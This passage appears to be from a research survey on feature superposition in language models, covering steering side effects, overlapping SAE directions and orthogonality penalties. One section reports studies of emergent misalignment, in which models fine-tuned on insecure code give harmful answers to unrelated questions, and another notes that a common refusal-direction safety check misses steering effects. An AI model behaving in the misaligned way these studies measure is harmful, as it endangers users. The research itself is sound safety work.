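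To check the directions, they computed the cosine similarity between each direction and each of 301 words, then compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In Gemma-3-12B, many pairs of directions had cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Scales on which people gave similar ratings tended to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.76. Three principal components captured 40–55% of the variance in the words' scores on all 28 directions, compared with about 11% if the scores were uncorrelated.

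The researchers then moved a word's embedding along one direction by 35% of its length and rescaled it to its original length. They asked the model which of two opposite words it associated more with the altered word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind".

If an embedding starts at right angles to two directions, this procedure gives it a cosine similarity of 0.33 with the intended direction. Its similarity with the other direction becomes 0.10 if the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each other, and 0.02 if they have a cosine similarity of 0.05. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the measured side effects also grew roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between directions. They averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

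The experiment shows that moving an embedding affects the model's judgements, but it compared different pairs of directions without changing the overlap within any pair. Features with closely aligned directions tend to be closer in meaning, so later layers might connect them even if their directions were at right angles.

### Whether the overlap carries meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that overlap between related features carries information and that removing it would distort the model's concepts. Their main evidence comes from whitening, which other researchers had used to reduce side effects. Whitening makes the embeddings vary equally in all directions and removes the correlations between them. It lowered the average correlation between the model's scores and human ratings by about 20%.

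Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in 1986 that overlapping representations let a network generalise, because what it learns about one concept carries over to related ones. This fits the view that overlap is organised. Some side effects may be reasonable inferences. If people usually associate beauty with kindness, a model that starts to rate winter as more beautiful should perhaps also rate it as kinder.

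However, besides removing overlap, whitening also stretches the directions along which embeddings vary least. This can amplify noise, so some of the 20% fall may not be due to lost overlap.

The overlap may also come partly from how the researchers built the directions. "Kind" sounds better than "cruel", and "beautiful" sounds better than "ugly", so both directions could contain a shared good–bad feature even if the model has separate, orthogonal features for kindness and beauty. The French direction that contained some formality had the same problem. If this is the explanation, someone could remove the good–bad part from a steering vector without changing how the model represents either concept.

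### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, ran a much broader test on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, and measured how steering each one affected the others:

1. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed their own behaviour.
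2. They steered the model along each direction at five strengths while it answered up to 96 prompts, ranging from coding questions to borderline harmful requests.
3. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line relating steering strength to the score, and used it to calculate the total change over the range of strengths.

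Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to cause these effects.

Cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours held out of the fit. The best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. A common safety check is to compute a steering vector's cosine similarity with the direction for refusing requests. This similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a low value does not show that a steering vector is safe.

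The prediction of symmetry also failed. In 18–26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects.

These results do not rule out interference, because the prediction of symmetry assumes that the model reads each feature along the direction that steering adds. Suppose the steering directions for two features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model reads the features with (1, −1) and (0.33, 1). Each readout gives about 1 for its own direction. Steering feature 1 raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.33, but steering feature 2 changes the reading of feature 1 by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the model read each feature along its steering direction,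 both readings would instead rise by 0.6, the cosine similarity of the two directions.

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method allows for such differences. It uses only unsteered text to learn how changes to activations pass through later layers, then applies a separate probe for each behaviour to the predicted result. The method correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects.

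A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. In this pattern, initiative, depth of explanation and similar behaviours increased together while concision decreased, or the reverse. When the researchers removed the pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged. Differences in answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

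Cosine similarity may have worked better in the embedding study because the task was simpler. Kozlowski and colleagues altered one word and asked the model to choose between two associations. Ong and colleagues steered at every position and judged whole answers, which gave later computations more chances to change the effect.

### Unrelated features with similar directions

Overlap between related concepts may be useful, but some overlapping features seem unrelated. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared written descriptions of SAE latents in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small to find pairs with different meanings but similar directions. Steering along one latent shifted the model's predictions towards words associated with the other. This effect grew with the pair's cosine similarity, even when the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning.

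Part of this result follows from the geometry. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to a target direction contains 0.4 times that direction, so adding it partly steers the target itself. The experiment therefore does not show that the two latents are separate features that disturb each other on ordinary text. A different way of choosing steering vectors produced effects about ten times as large, but those effects hardly depended on how much the latents overlapped.

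Many of the unexpected pairs appeared in both models. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a less obvious connection in 459,229 of these shared pairs, and at least one found a plausible connection in only 27.7%. In a separate test, a language model compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions differed just as much. It chose the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some apparently unrelated features may therefore have a weak connection that isn't in their descriptions.

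Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in language models is not random. Random starting weights, which give rise to incidental polysemanticity, cannot easily explain the recurring pairs on their own. Correlations in the training text could produce these pairs, just as correlated classes led separately trained classifiers to similar arrangements. Similar errors by the two models' SAEs could also contribute.

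Overlaps in the small models also predicted some effects in larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For place-related features, three larger models favoured place names 2 to 4 percentage points more often with text associated with high-overlap features than with random text. For numbers, high-overlap text had less effect than low-overlap text in two of the three models, and several other types of feature showed no clear transfer. The researchers selected these pairs by their overlap in the small models, so the results do not show that the larger models have the same overlaps.

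### How fine-tuning could strengthen harmful features

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write code with security flaws may give harmful answers to everyday questions. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because the features for insecure code overlap with features for toxic content.

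Let d_code be the direction of an insecure-code feature. If fine-tuning strengthens this feature, the change in an activation is roughly

Δh ≈ α d_code

where α is the size of the change. The reading of another feature j, with direction dⱼ, then changes by

Δfⱼ = dⱼ·Δh ≈ α(dⱼ·d_code)

If a toxicity feature has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the insecure-code feature, it increases by 0.2 for every increase of 1 in the insecure-code feature.

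This argument leaves out that training changes activations by changing weights. Consider a linear layer and a training step of size η that moves its output for input x along d_code. For another input x′, the same step moves the output by η(x·x′)d_code. The side effect therefore depends on how similar the inputs are as well as how much the features overlap. Activations often share a large common component, which could make training on code also change the outputs for unrelated questions, but this does not follow from the original argument.

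Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on secure or insecure code and asked them eight unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The researchers excluded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted each remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30.

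To measure overlap, the researchers found the 100 SAE latents most strongly correlated with each of insecure code, secure code and toxic text. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between each code group and the toxic group, much like the comparison of safety and language latents.

| Model | Similarity of secure-code latents to toxic latents | Similarity of insecure-code latents to toxic latents | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
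|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. In every model, insecure code was closer to toxic text than secure code was, and fine-tuning on it led to more misaligned answers. The same pattern held for health, career and legal advice in Gemma-2 2B, where incorrect advice had similarities to toxic text of 0.25–0.28 and led to 297–419 misaligned answers, compared with about 0.05 and 30–41 for correct advice.

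Similarity predicts misaligned answers poorly across model families. Llama had the highest similarity for insecure code but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Across all five models, the rank correlation between similarity and misaligned answers after training on insecure code is only 0.3. Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code, although its similarity in that case was 0.047, about what random directions would give.

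The high similarities may have other explanations. The researchers identified the code latents using prompts that asked the model to classify each example as secure or insecure. Some of these latents may therefore represent a general judgement that something is bad, which could also apply to toxic text. Latents that belong to both groups could also inflate the scores. About 17 shared latents out of 100 would be enough to raise the average from 0.05 to 0.21, even if the other latents overlapped no more than random directions do.

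### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether feature geometry could help prevent emergent misalignment. They mixed secure and insecure code, then removed the half of the examples whose activations were closest to the toxic directions. They compared this with removing half at random and, for the smaller model, with filtering by a language model's ratings of how dangerous each example was.

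| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 53 |
| Filtered by the model-based judge | 59 | Not reported |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |

Geometric filtering worked much better than random removal in both models, but the difference between it and the judge was negligible. Counts near 60 would typically vary by seven or eight by chance, even if every answer were independent. The judge's instructions also suited the task poorly, because they covered violence, sexual content and criminal planning and excluded code that was merely buggy. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper omits the total number of answers, so readers cannot convert the counts into rates.

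The models' perplexity on insecure code provides some evidence against the explanation that the geometric filter simply removed more of that code. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. It was 1.760 after geometric filtering and 1.766 after random removal, so the two models had learned insecure code about equally well. It was 1.820 after filtering by the judge.

Even so, the filter does not directly test whether overlap causes misalignment. It scores each example by how closely the example's activation aligns with toxic directions. A high score could come from interference, but the example could also activate a toxic feature directly, in which case training would strengthen that feature without any overlap. Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational, and say that a causal test would have to change the distance between features and see whether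 misalignment changes too.

### Training features to be almost orthogonal

Miller and colleagues came closer to such a test for steering. They reduced the overlap between SAE directions and measured how cleanly they could replace one concept with another. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on the squared dot products between its decoder directions. They used three penalty strengths and a version without a penalty.
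2. They fixed the decoder directions, placed the SAE inside the model so that every activation at that layer passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems.
3. While the model solved problems about a named person, they replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another. With 12 names and 30 problems, this gave 3,960 tests.

Some overlap must remain, because the lower limit given earlier requires each direction's squared cosine similarities with the others in this 2,304-dimensional layer to add up to at least 27 on average. But if the overlap is spread evenly, each pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, which may have little effect on later layers.

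The strictest penalty raised the share of answers containing the new name from 62.2% to 74.9%, without a significant change in maths accuracy. The intended change therefore succeeded more often, but it did not necessarily have fewer side effects. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the model's text before and after each replacement. Text similarity is the share of the original text that remained in the same order. Feature divergence measures how much the set of active latents changed, so lower is better. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

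| Concepts replaced | Penalty | Text similarity | Feature divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | None | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) |
| First names | Strictest | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |
| Animals | None | 0.761 (0.741–0.774) | 0.259 (0.248–0.272) |
| Animals | Strictest | 0.819 (0.803–0.835) | 0.246 (0.234–0.259) |
| Locations | None | 0.898 (0.879–0.914) | 0.236 (0.202–0.269) |
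| Locations | Strictest | 0.894 (0.879–0.905) | 0.182 (0.167–0.198) |

For animals, the strictest penalty clearly improved text similarity, but the intervals for feature divergence overlap. For locations, it lowered feature divergence but left text similarity about the same. For first names, both measures improved slightly, but the intervals for text similarity overlap. The paper's main text reports the improvement in text similarity for locations, but its table shows it for animals.

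The results at the intermediate penalties are harder to reconcile with the interference account. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty increased, so side effects should have fallen too, but for first names both intermediate penalties gave worse results than no penalty. Text similarity fell to 0.746 and 0.730, and feature divergence rose to 0.254 and 0.235. For animals, text similarity did rise at every step.

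In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the model more likely to use the new name, and the two strictest settings also removed the old name more reliably. Stricter penalties therefore improved the intended change in both models, but the evidence that they reduce side effects depends on the concept and the measure.

The experiment also changed other things besides overlap. With the strictest penalty, the SAE used only about two-thirds as many latents as it did with no penalty, so there were fewer features to disturb. The researchers also retrained the model around each SAE, which may have taught it to use the latents differently. Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces superposition without changing a model's capabilities, so nobody has yet isolated the effect of overlap on steering in a full language model.
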